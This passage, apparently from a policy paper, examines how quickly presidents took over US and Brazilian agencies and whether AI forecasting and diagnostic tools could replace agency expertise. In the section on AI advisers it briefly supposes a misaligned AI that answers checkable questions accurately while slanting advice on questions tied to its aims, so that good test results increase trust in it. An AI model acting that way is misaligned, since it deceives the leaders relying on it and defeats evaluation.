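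Capture weakens Roberts's accountability argument, which assumes that the president, whom voters can dismiss, makes the decisions. If someone else steers the president, a strict chain of command passes their wishes down to every official, and voters don't know whom to blame. A commission that listens to Congress would then be an advantage, provided that nobody has captured Congress too.

But no legal rule can delay only captured presidents, and most presidents are presumably honest. If one presidency in a hundred is captured, a rule that delays every president is worth having only if it prevents more than 99 times as much harm in the captured presidency as it causes in each ordinary one. That is plausible for control of prosecutions, elections or armed force, where a few months of misuse could do lasting damage, but much less plausible for most economic regulation.

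The harm to honest presidents also depends on the kind of delay. A fourteen-year term delays every president equally, however good the reason for wanting someone new. A requirement to state charges and hear the official's answer delays an honest president by a few weeks, and journalists and judges can then check the charges.

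## Recorded attempts to take over agencies and how long they took

Eight prominent takeover attempts in the United States and Brazil suggest that a president can usually replace an agency's leaders within two months, and can stop its work even faster. Making an agency do something new took much longer, and in several cases it never happened. The main exception was a vaccine committee small enough for the health secretary to replace all its members at once.

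The table shows the number of days from the first formal order or, if there wasn't one, from the start of the presidency or the president's first public attack. "Control changed" means the leader had removed or replaced the people who ran the body, and "output changed" means its work first visibly differed.

| Body and starting date | Main protection | Lever | Days to changed control | Days to changed output | Reversal |
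|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development, January 20, 2025 | Statute; aid groups and contractors | Spending freeze, then staff leave | 14 | 4 (most work stopped) | Courts ordered payment for finished work, but nobody restored the agency |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, February 1, 2025 | Money from the Fed; staff union, consumer groups | New acting head, orders to stop work | 2 | 2 (much work stopped) | Courts blocked mass layoffs from March 2025 |
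| US vaccine advisory committee, June 9, 2025 | Law on balanced membership; medical associations | Dismissal of all 17 members | 2 | 17 (first changed recommendation) | A judge suspended appointments and votes after 280 days |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, August 27, 2025 | Senate-confirmed head; support mostly from one party | Dismissal of the director | 1 | 40 (new COVID-19 vaccine advice) | The judge suspended the new advice in March 2026, but the director did not return |
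| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 1, 2025 | Published methods; economists and investors | Dismissal of the commissioner | 0 for removal, 371 for a confirmed successor | No sign of altered estimates | The president withdrew his first nominee |
| Brazil's space institute, July 19, 2019 | Scientific reputation, public data | Dismissal of the director | 14 | No sign of altered figures | None |
| Brazil's environmental enforcement agency, January 1, 2019 | Tenure for career staff; foreign donors | Dismissal of regional heads, new rules on fines | 58 | Within a year (fines fell by about a third) | A judge suspended its head in 2021, and a new president changed course in 2023 |
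| Brazil's health regulator, October 21, 2020 | Fixed terms; doctors and state governments | Public pressure | Never | Never (it approved the vaccine after 88 days) | None needed |

### Stopping work at USAID and the consumer bureau

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign aid. Four days later the State Department told organizations to stop nearly all the projects they ran for the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Most of the agency's output therefore stopped ten days before the administration took over its headquarters.

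On February 1, 2025, two security officials at USAID refused to let members of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, into restricted systems. The administration put both officials on leave, and the team got in. On February 3, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was the agency's acting head. By March 10 he had canceled 83 percent of its programs, and on July 1 the State Department absorbed what was left.

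USAID had legal protection because Congress had written it into law in 1998. In March 2025 a district judge found that DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling the agency, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. The Supreme Court let stand an order to pay contractors for work they had already finished. Little of the agency remained by the time a court could have considered whether to restore it.

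A new aid policy took much longer. In September 2025 the State Department published a plan to replace many projects run by charities and contractors with health agreements between governments. Kenya signed the first agreement in December, more than ten months after the freeze. Even then, the department drew on clinics and supply chains that earlier programs had set up.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lost control of its work just as quickly but kept much of its staff. Congress created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders, and the Federal Reserve funds it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, the president has been able to fire its director at will. Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025. Two days later the acting head told staff to stop issuing rules and opening cases. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took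 over on February 7 and halted most of the bureau's remaining work.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's union sued, and in March 2025 a district judge blocked mass layoffs. The administration first tried to cut up to 90 percent of employees, then submitted a smaller plan a year later. On June 19, the appeals court refused to let that plan take effect immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Reuters puts the proposed cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts it at about half of the remaining workforce, which suggests that they started from different headcounts.

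In July 2026 the bureau and its union agreed to freeze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and a judge ratified the agreement (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump's nominee told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many workers the agency needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). Vought's term as acting director ended on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over (Berry 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

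Many of the staff have thus outlasted the man who tried to dismiss them, although more than a quarter left during 2025. But the lawsuits protected their jobs much better than their work, because the acting director still decided what they did. Williams (2026) writes in *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms* that when Vought testified to a House committee in July 2026, he was unapologetic about his attempts to cut the bureau's regulation and supervision. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report on changes to the bureau's priorities and workforce by GAO, Congress's auditors, did not come out until December 1, 2026, 22 months after Chopra's dismissal.

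The bureau's leaders also redirected some of its work. In April 2025 they planned to halve the number of examinations and focus more on large banks than on newer financial companies. In November they proposed narrower rules on lending discrimination and on data about small-business loans. Stopping work had taken two days, while drafting replacement rules took about nine months, and the rules still had to go through public comment.

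Redirecting an agency takes less additional time than these dates suggest if a leader can halt work selectively. Within weeks of the takeover, the bureau dropped its lawsuits against several large financial companies. A captured leader could reward one bank by dropping its case and punish another by letting its case continue, which takes no new rules and very little expertise. A leader could use USAID's freeze in a similar way, by threatening to cut off a foreign government's aid long before a new aid program exists.

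### How a vaccine committee changed direction in 17 days

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its advice is unusually influential because several laws tie insurance coverage to it. Private insurers, for example, have to cover the vaccines it recommends, at no cost to the patient.

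On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), and he appointed the first replacements two days later. Choosing new members had usually taken about two years, with a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a detailed review, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). On June 26 the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines as routine, and in December it voted 8 to 3 to weaken the advice that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC adopted all three changes.

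ACIP was easy to redirect because a few appointees decide its recommendations by vote. New members can change a recommendation without winning over a large workforce. The expertise gap does little to protect this kind of body unless the law requires its members to be experts.

The law did require that in ACIP's case. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy 2026), a federal judge's ruling of March 16, concluded that the new committee probably violated a law on the balance of advisory panels. Even on a generous reading, only six of its fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy suspended the three votes and the appointments of thirteen members, but not the appointments of two whom Kennedy had named after the plaintiffs asked for the order.

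The same ruling suspended a much larger change that had bypassed even Kennedy's own committee. On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director had cut the number of vaccines recommended as routine for all children from seventeen to eleven, on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies. Murphy found that Congress had given ACIP a role that the CDC could not bypass, and that the only reason the government gave for bypassing it was the president's instructions.

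The childhood schedule was in force for only 70 days, partly because its opponents were already suing. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over an earlier decision and kept adding new decisions to the complaint. They asked for an emergency order on January 26, and Murphy ruled 49 days later. The committee's first vote stood for about nine months, from the meeting to the ruling.

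The lawsuit began over Kennedy's instruction in May 2025 to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, but Murphy did not suspend that instruction. He had no clear basis for doing so, because it was either only a preliminary step or had been replaced by the CDC's later changes. According to the ruling, the CDC had followed the instruction only in part. It left the decision about vaccinating children to families and doctors instead of removing the vaccine from the schedule, as Kennedy had ordered.

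The ruling that stopped the redirection also halted the committee's work. By early October 2026, ACIP had not met since the ruling and had canceled two meetings, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond 2026). The government appealed the block on the appointments but not the suspension of the votes or the new childhood schedule. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer argued that any new members might also face a challenge. The chief judge of the appeals court said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointments.

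Each side blamed the other for the standstill. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the government accused a single judge of freezing "the architecture of the national immunization system." BioWorld (2026) countered that Kennedy could have appointed people who met the requirements but had tried to change the committee's charter instead.

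The standstill can do harm because, according to an expert quoted in ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*, insurers and federal programs may not cover newly licensed vaccines without a recommendation from ACIP. A leader captured by an adviser who wants fewer people vaccinated might settle for a committee that never meets. Courts can often undo a decision, but they are much worse at making an unwilling government run an agency well.

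Other organizations filled part of the gap. The pediatricians published their own schedule in August 2025, several northeastern states formed a public health coalition, and the main association of health insurers promised to keep covering the earlier list through the end of 2026. Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose their protection from lawsuits. Carpenter argued that an agency is protected when it provides something unique, but here the public was protected because families could get similar advice elsewhere.

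The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her post during this dispute. The Senate had confirmed her in July 2025, and the administration announced her departure on August 27. She later told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause, which Kennedy denied. Several top CDC officials resigned in protest, and the next day Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director. O'Neill adopted the committee's COVID-19 changes on October 6 and signed the new childhood schedule in January.

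The resignations publicized the dispute but also removed people who might have slowed the changes from inside. An official facing a suspected capture would also have to choose between resigning and staying, and it is hard to say in general which is better. Resigning probably helps most when the official can give the public new evidence.

### Whether the labor statistics changed

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth in July and made unusually large cuts to its estimates for the previous two months. Within hours, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the figures. He controlled who held the top post, but there is no sign that he gained control of the figures.

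William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence of manipulation in the intervening year. The bureau reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

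These unwelcome figures are better evidence than the bureau's September 2025 revision, which found about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. Most of the missing job growth was from Joe Biden's presidency, and the White House was happy to publicize the revision.

The commissioner has little chance to change the estimates, because career staff calculate them by published methods and the commissioner normally sees them only once they are finished. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee and career staff would approve any change to its data or methods. A leader who wanted false numbers would have to get many people to cooperate or change the method in a way that outside economists would notice.

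Small distortions would be harder to notice. The monthly jobs estimate has a margin of sampling error of more than 100,000 jobs, so adding 30,000 jobs a month would not stand out. After a year, the total would be 360,000 too high. The BLS checks its total once a year against employers' unemployment insurance records, and this would remove the invented jobs. But honest errors of this size are common, so the correction would not prove that anyone had cheated, and it might come after an election.

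The bureau could, however, measure less than before. According to Mutikani, a shortage of resources led it to collect fewer consumer prices and stop publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from calculating the unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace. Underfunding had begun under earlier presidents of both parties, so McEntarfer's dismissal alone does not explain these losses.

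Missing statistics might suit a captured leader better than false ones, because falsifying a figure can leave records and witnesses, while a government can blame a canceled survey on the budget. Matsumoto's appointment reassured economists, and a more patient leader might exploit that kind of trust by appointing a respected insider who secretly shared the leader's aims. Such a person would attract far less suspicion than Antoni did.

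### Brazil under Bolsonaro

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, also dismissed the head of an agency whose numbers he disliked. The National Institute for Space Research (INPE) measures deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images. On July 19, 2019, after INPE's alerts showed a steep rise in clearing, Bolsonaro called the data lies and suggested that the director, Ricardo Galvão, might be working for an activist group. Galvão defended the data in public and lost his post two weeks later. An air force officer replaced him temporarily.

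That November INPE reported that the area cleared had grown by about 30 percent in a year, to 9,762 square kilometers, the most in more than a decade. The figures for the next two years were even higher. INPE published its data and methods, and other groups could make their own estimates from satellite images, so invented figures would have been easy to challenge.

The government had more control over when the public saw the deforestation figures. In 2021 the annual report showed 13,235 square kilometers of clearing, the most in fifteen years. The report was dated October 27, but the government released it on November 18, after a United Nations climate conference at which Brazil had promoted its environmental record. Controlling the head of an agency may be enough to delay bad news for a few weeks, even if the staff still produce it.

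INPE's accuracy did little to protect the forest because Bolsonaro had more success taking over Ibama, the agency that fines and raids illegal loggers and miners. On February 28, 2019, his environment minister, Ricardo Salles, dismissed 21 of its 27 state heads. A month later, the agency took away the supervisory post of an inspector who had once fined Bolsonaro for fishing in a nature reserve. New rules sent fines to conciliation hearings, few of which took place. The number of fines fell by about a third in 2019, to its lowest level in more than twenty years.

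Some of Ibama's inspectors kept working. In April 2020 a television program showed them destroying the equipment of illegal gold miners on Indigenous land. The government responded by dismissing the agency's director of environmental protection and, soon afterwards, two coordinators who had organized such raids. Bolsonaro did not have to persuade the inspectors themselves, because he had intervened well below the top of the agency, among the people who decided where inspectors went and whether fines had consequences.

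In May 2021 a Supreme Court judge suspended Ibama's president for 90 days during an investigation into illegal timber exports, and Salles resigned a month later. By then the weaker enforcement had lasted more than two years. The lasting reversal came in 2023, when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president and told the agency to enforce the law again. By 2025 annual deforestation was about half its 2022 level.

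Brazil's constitution gives career officials tenure after three years, so many experienced inspectors were still there in 2023. USAID would be much harder to revive because its staff are gone. An agency that keeps its career staff may be unable to stop a captured leader from halting its work, but it can probably resume that work much sooner after the leader leaves.

Bolsonaro never gained control of Anvisa, the health regulator. Its five directors serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only in narrow circumstances, such as a criminal conviction. In October 2020 Bolsonaro canceled the health ministry's plan to buy CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that his rival João Doria, the governor of São Paulo, was promoting. Anvisa's head was Antônio Barra Torres, a retired admiral and friend of Bolsonaro who had joined him at a rally early in the pandemic.

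Bolsonaro's friendship with Anvisa's leadership did not stop the agency from approving CoronaVac. In November 2020 Anvisa paused the vaccine's trial after a volunteer died, although the organizers said the death was unrelated to the vaccine. Bolsonaro claimed the pause as a victory. Anvisa let the trial resume two days later, and on January 17, 2021, all five directors voted to approve CoronaVac and the Oxford vaccine for emergency use. Doria's government gave the first dose that afternoon.

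In December 2021, Anvisa approved Pfizer's vaccine for children aged five to eleven. Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of the officials responsible, who were already receiving threats. He also asked what interest lay behind the decision, and Barra Torres told him in an open letter to present evidence of corruption or withdraw the remark. Barra Torres served until his term ended in December 2024.

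Bolsonaro had appointed someone whose aims seemed close to his own, but a fixed term left that person free to disagree with him. One of President Erdoğan's central bank governors also unexpectedly disagreed with him, but Erdoğan could dismiss him within months. Anvisa's independence had limits, because it could approve a vaccine but not buy one, and the federal government did not sign a contract with Pfizer until March 2021. Children's vaccinations began only 29 days after the approval, once the health ministry had held a public consultation.

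### Which allies could impose a cost

Almost every agency in these cases had allies who objected in public, but objections alone rarely changed anything. Economists condemned McEntarfer's dismissal and scientists around the world defended Galvão, yet neither official got the job back. The allies who made a difference controlled a vote, a lawsuit or a resource that the leader needed.

Republican senators could defeat Antoni's nomination, so Trump withdrew it. They also protected part of USAID's work. In July 2025 Congress canceled nearly $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request, but senators first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the HIV program that George W. Bush had started. PEPFAR's longtime supporters came from both parties and included many evangelical Christians. Most of USAID's other beneficiaries lived abroad and couldn't vote in U.S. elections.

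The pediatricians and the CFPB's union had lawyers, members directly harmed by the decisions, and enough money to keep a case going for more than a year. Vaccine makers had more money than either and stood to lose sales, but a legal expert in BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* expected them to stay out of the dispute over the childhood vaccine schedule. Companies that need the health department's goodwill for their next product have good reason not to sue it, so an agency should be cautious about counting them as allies. Moderna did challenge the FDA, but that dispute was over its own flu vaccine.

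In Brazil, São Paulo's state government helped Anvisa most, because it had millions of doses of CoronaVac ready. If Anvisa had rejected the vaccine for political reasons, Doria could have blamed Bolsonaro for keeping the doses in storage while people died.

A penalty affects a leader only if it harms something the leader cares about. In August 2019 Norway and Germany suspended tens of millions of dollars for protecting the Amazon. Bolsonaro replied that they should spend the money on reforesting Germany. The suspension probably hurt Ibama more than Bolsonaro, because the money was for a policy he didn't want.

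The cost can also be large but spread too thinly. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much uncertainty about economic policy rose after McEntarfer's dismissal and estimated the effect on the economy. It concluded that public trust in official statistics brings benefits of about $25 for every $1 of the bureau's budget. The paper describes this figure as rough, and the dismissal's effect is hard to isolate because Trump had announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the day before. Erica Groshen is also a former head of the BLS. Even if the estimate is right, the loss was divided among millions of businesses and households.

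### Attempts that left no record

The table includes these eight cases mainly because they are famous, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often takeovers succeed. It rarely makes the news when an adviser talks a president out of dismissing an official, or when a department answers an improper request with months of questions until the minister loses interest. The CDC's partial compliance with Kennedy's COVID-19 instruction is on record largely because doctors sued the government.

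The leaders removed or replaced the people in charge in seven of the eight cases, or 88 percent. If there were two unrecorded failures for every recorded attempt, the true rate would be 7 in 24, or 29 percent. Nobody knows how many failures went unrecorded. Some successes also go unrecorded, because officials may give way out of fear, and counting them would raise the rate.

The durations are more reliable than the success rate, because most of the dates come from public orders, votes and rulings. But the starting points are partly arbitrary, since Trump's allies had planned to shrink the CFPB long before February 2025 and Kennedy had criticized vaccine advisers for years. Counting from the first order therefore measures how fast a prepared leader can act. An adviser steering a captured leader might prepare just as carefully, so the short times may be realistic there too.

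The leaders in these cases also announced what they wanted, so opponents knew early what to oppose. The pediatricians sued within six weeks of Kennedy's first instruction on COVID-19 vaccines because he had posted a video about it. A captured leader who gave orders privately, or gave an ordinary reason for each one, might make the same changes in control but face the first lawsuit much later.

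## Performance tests of whether AI can replace an agency's expertise

AI systems now predict hurricane tracks better than the US government's forecasters, and the best language models roughly match professional economists at estimating economic statistics. Carpenter warned that an agency's autonomy "will not be stable" if politicians can easily find compelling alternatives to its plans, and an AI adviser could supply such alternatives. But nearly all the tests measure prediction, which is only one part of an agency's expertise. A captured leader could still overrule an agency on the advice of an inaccurate AI, as long as the leader believed it was accurate.

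### How an AI adviser changes the leader's choice

In the earlier model of deference, a leader overrules an agency if b² > V + C, where V is the leader's uncertainty about a policy's effects. With b = 0.8, V = 1 and C = 0, the leader defers. If an AI adviser cuts V to 0.4, the leader overrules the agency unless C is at least 0.24.

The adviser in this example knows much less than the agency, which observes the shock exactly. To replace the agency, the adviser only has to reduce the leader's uncertainty until what remains harms the leader less than the disagreement with the agency would.

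| Disagreement (b) | Political cost (C) | Share of uncertainty the adviser must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 10% |

In the second row, the adviser's predictions need a correlation of only 0.6 with the truth, because 0.6² is 0.36. An adviser could therefore be much less accurate than the agency's experts and still end the agency's protection. Tests of whether AI outperforms experts set a higher standard than the one in the model.

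The leader also acts on the uncertainty he or she *believes* remains. Suppose the leader thinks the adviser has cut V to 0.4, but it is still 1. The leader overrules the agency and loses 1 on average, but would have lost only 0.64 by deferring. The average loss rises to 1.6 if the adviser's predictions are unrelated to the truth and the leader adjusts the policy to follow them, because the false corrections add 0.6 to the variance.

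An honest leader might eventually notice these losses, although a policy's effects can take years to appear and usually have several causes. The party steering a captured leader has no reason to point them out. A misaligned adviser could also answer accurately every question anyone can check and slant its advice only on the few questions that matter to its aims. Good test results would then make the leader trust it more.

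### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts provide some of the best evidence because they can be checked within days. The National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes a yearly comparison of its forecasts with those of the leading computer models. Conventional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while the newer AI models learn patterns from records of past weather.

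Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored forecasts from the 2025 season, when the center issued 240 for the Atlantic. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly more accurately than the official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate 48 to 120 hours ahead, even though the official forecasts set accuracy records there. The human forecasters had begun consulting AI models that season, so the test compared AI alone with experts who could often use it.

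Experts did better on a storm's strength. In the Atlantic, the official wind speed forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about as accurate as DeepMind's at other lead times. They also predicted rapid strengthening better than the models did, but that comparison covers 2023 to 2025 and so probably leaves out DeepMind's model, which was new in 2025.

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks seems to have grown. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official forecasts through September 6, while the two were about even on intensity. In October, conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model showed it heading from the start toward the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore,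 according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Part of the center's disadvantage is deliberate. Its forecasters change a forecast gradually, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because officials use it to decide on evacuations. Lowry notes that DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell had much smaller errors than the official one but shifted erratically at first.

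The center's statistics also show roughly how much uncertainty an AI adviser could remove. Two days ahead, the average error of the official Atlantic track forecasts was 72 percent smaller than that of a simple method based on past storms and the storm's current motion. DeepMind's error was slightly smaller than the official forecasts'. Squaring the remaining 28 percent leaves about 8 percent of the original uncertainty, so the AI model removes more than 90 percent, far above the 36 percent in the example.

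Anyone can now use this AI model. Google DeepMind announced in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it was releasing the model's code and weights, along with a smaller version that runs in a free online notebook. If a president wanted a different hurricane policy from the center's, the center's skill at predicting tracks would offer it little protection. But presidents seldom have a reason to disagree with the center about where a storm is going, so b is usually close to zero.

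The AI model depends on the agencies it competes with, so a leader who replaced the forecasters with AI would still need the crews who fly into storms to collect observations. The model starts each forecast from data on current atmospheric conditions, much of which governments collect, and it was trained on expert records of nearly 5,000 storms. Cangialosi and Martinez, who scored the official forecasts, also co-authored DeepMind's paper. The center's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because there are more observations, including those from aircraft.

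Forecasters also know which model to trust. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that during Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the US government's main conventional model missed the storm's position five days ahead by an average of more than 500 miles. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that the official five-day error was about half its recent average. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than using historical averages. A leader who judged the model by its track forecasts would badly underestimate how dangerous a storm was.

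In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center's official forecast is more skillful and consistent than any individual model. That is broadly right for conventional models over several seasons, but the center's own scores show it was wrong for DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025. The center would probably protect its reputation better by claiming to be the best judge of AI forecasts than by claiming to outperform them all.

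### Economic forecasts

Central banks employ economists to estimate statistics such as inflation before the official figures come out. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to four language models that could search the web. The models made hourly estimates of sixteen US indicators before their official release between December 2025 and May 2026, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

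The main score measured how well each model's departures from the economists' consensus explained stock price movements just after a release. The consensus scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively tying with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, and the other three models scored somewhat lower. The models tended to beat the economists on production and housing but not on consumer spending and prices. Retail sales and two measures of consumer prices accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall.

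Zhao and colleagues also used simulated bets to compare the models with the Federal Reserve's regional banks:

- *Economic growth.* Three of the four language models beat the Atlanta Fed, but none beat the New York Fed.
- *Unemployment.* The best language model beat the Chicago Fed.
- *Inflation.* The Cleveland Fed beat all four.

These bets covered figures for only two months, so luck may explain some of the results. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results also depend on how people use a model. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 on its own and 0.020 as part of a team in which one agent did the research and another checked it.

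Four of the five Fed estimates that Zhao and colleagues examined use essentially public government statistics, and only the Chicago Fed's adds private sources. A rival adviser could therefore work from much the same information, as long as the statistical agencies kept collecting it.

Many other studies test AI on past events because it is quicker, but this can make a model look much better than it is. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected hourly inflation forecasts from GPT-4 Turbo from May 2024 to June 2025. It also collected retrospective "forecasts" by telling the model to pretend it was an earlier date, going back to 2019, and to ignore everything that happened later. The retrospective forecasts followed actual inflation closely until about April 2023, when the model's training data may have ended, and were much less accurate after that. The real-time forecasts were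 clearly worse than the Cleveland Fed's.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its poor forecasts reveal little about current systems, but backtests can still mislead if a model has already seen the data. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) found in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* that simulated forecasters were often more accurate than the real ones. Alam and colleagues include this among the studies that may have that problem. A leader who saw such a backtest could believe that V had fallen to 0.4 when it was still close to 1, even if nobody had lied.

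People may also keep an advantage when a shift in policy changes how the economy behaves. *LGB+* (2026) compared statistical and machine-learning methods with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. It suggests that judgment and current information give professionals an edge during such shifts, although most of them missed the inflation surge of 2021. A captured leader who redirected a central bank would cause this kind of shift, and an AI adviser's good record in ordinary years might then be a poor guide to its accuracy.

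### Forecasting contests and medical diagnosis

The forecasting site Metaculus covers a wider range of questions, closer to those a political leader might ask. In the site's own comparison from spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. That summer, an AI system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. AI has improved quickly since then.

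Contests like these may matter more to a captured leader than tests on a single subject, because they measure general judgment. An agency could lose an advantage in prediction within one presidential term and might not notice.

In medicine, AI already does much better than general doctors on some tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2025) describes an experiment in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and practicing physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering medical tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right up to 85.5 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the physicians, who weren't allowed to use reference materials.

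Specialists, or doctors free to consult references and colleagues, might have done better, and real patients often give less reliable answers than simulated ones. The experiment also tested diagnosis, while an FDA drug reviewer has to decide whether a company's trials show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. A good diagnostician may be poor at that. Still, a health secretary who already distrusts the FDA's doctors might find the 85.5 percent figure persuasive.

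### The FDA's own AI tools

The FDA has adopted AI quickly, but no one seems to have published a test of whether its tools judge a drug application as well as an experienced reviewer does. In 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, a language model that writes and summarizes reports for its staff. That December it announced plans to use AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps, in reviews, inspections and administration. The number of AI uses the agency reported rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The agency has also begun to use AI to examine clinical data, safety reports and imports, according to Med Device Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*.

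In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Current tools may make this mistake less often, but someone who knows the research is more likely to catch it. The agency has fewer such people than it used to, and it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

By July 2026 the AI program had also lost the commissioner who championed it, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency also created a post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI. Whoever fills such posts can influence which AI system the reviewers use and what instructions it follows.

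Federal agencies have used the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026 (FDA, 2026). The new name may make some officials more hesitant to disagree with Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, even though it doesn't make the tool more accurate.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI could also discover something that an agency's own experts don't know. Intelligence agencies have employed mathematicians for decades to look for weaknesses in cryptography. If an AI company's unreleased model found a weakness they had missed, the company would know more than the agencies, reversing the usual expertise gap. A leader with sole access to such a model could know things that no official could check.

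People might still need an agency in that situation. The company would have good reason to withhold the details, so outsiders could not check its claim, and it would profit from a reputation for such discoveries. Confirmation from a government agency would give the public a better reason to believe the claim. The agency would need enough expertise to judge the result, but not enough to discover it.

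### What the tests leave out

An agency's expertise has at least five parts, and a leader could take some of them over much more easily than others.

| Part of expertise | Example | Do the tests cover it? | How a leader could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Where a hurricane will go | Yes | With an AI adviser |
| Private data | A drug company's unpublished trial results | Barely | By ordering the agency to share its files, if the law allows |
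| Inspection and field knowledge | What a factory's records look like when someone has altered them | No | Slowly, by training or hiring new staff |
| Legal authority to certify | Approving a drug for sale | No | By appointing the official who signs |
| Accountability for error | Explaining a harmful approval to Congress | No | By taking the blame personally or finding someone else to take it |

Even for prediction, the tests mostly measure skill at forecasting events, whereas V is the leader's uncertainty about what a *policy* will do. A hurricane, for example, follows the same track whatever the president decides. Estimating next month's inflation is also much easier than estimating what inflation would be if the central bank halved its interest rate. Someone who is good at forecasting events is probably better than average at predicting the effects of policies, but these tests don't measure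 how much better.

Private data may protect an agency less than it seems to. DOGE's staff got into USAID's restricted systems within days, and an AI adviser could read such files far faster than a team of people. Legal authority offers even less protection because it passes to whoever holds the office, so an appointee with no medical training could approve a drug on an AI system's recommendation.

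AI could also make the government's decisions harder to challenge in court. Opponents have benefited when the government gave no technical reason for a decision, as when it bypassed its vaccine committee. An AI adviser that can write a detailed technical justification for any decision would make such omissions rarer, and judges might accept a well-written justification that an expert would reject.

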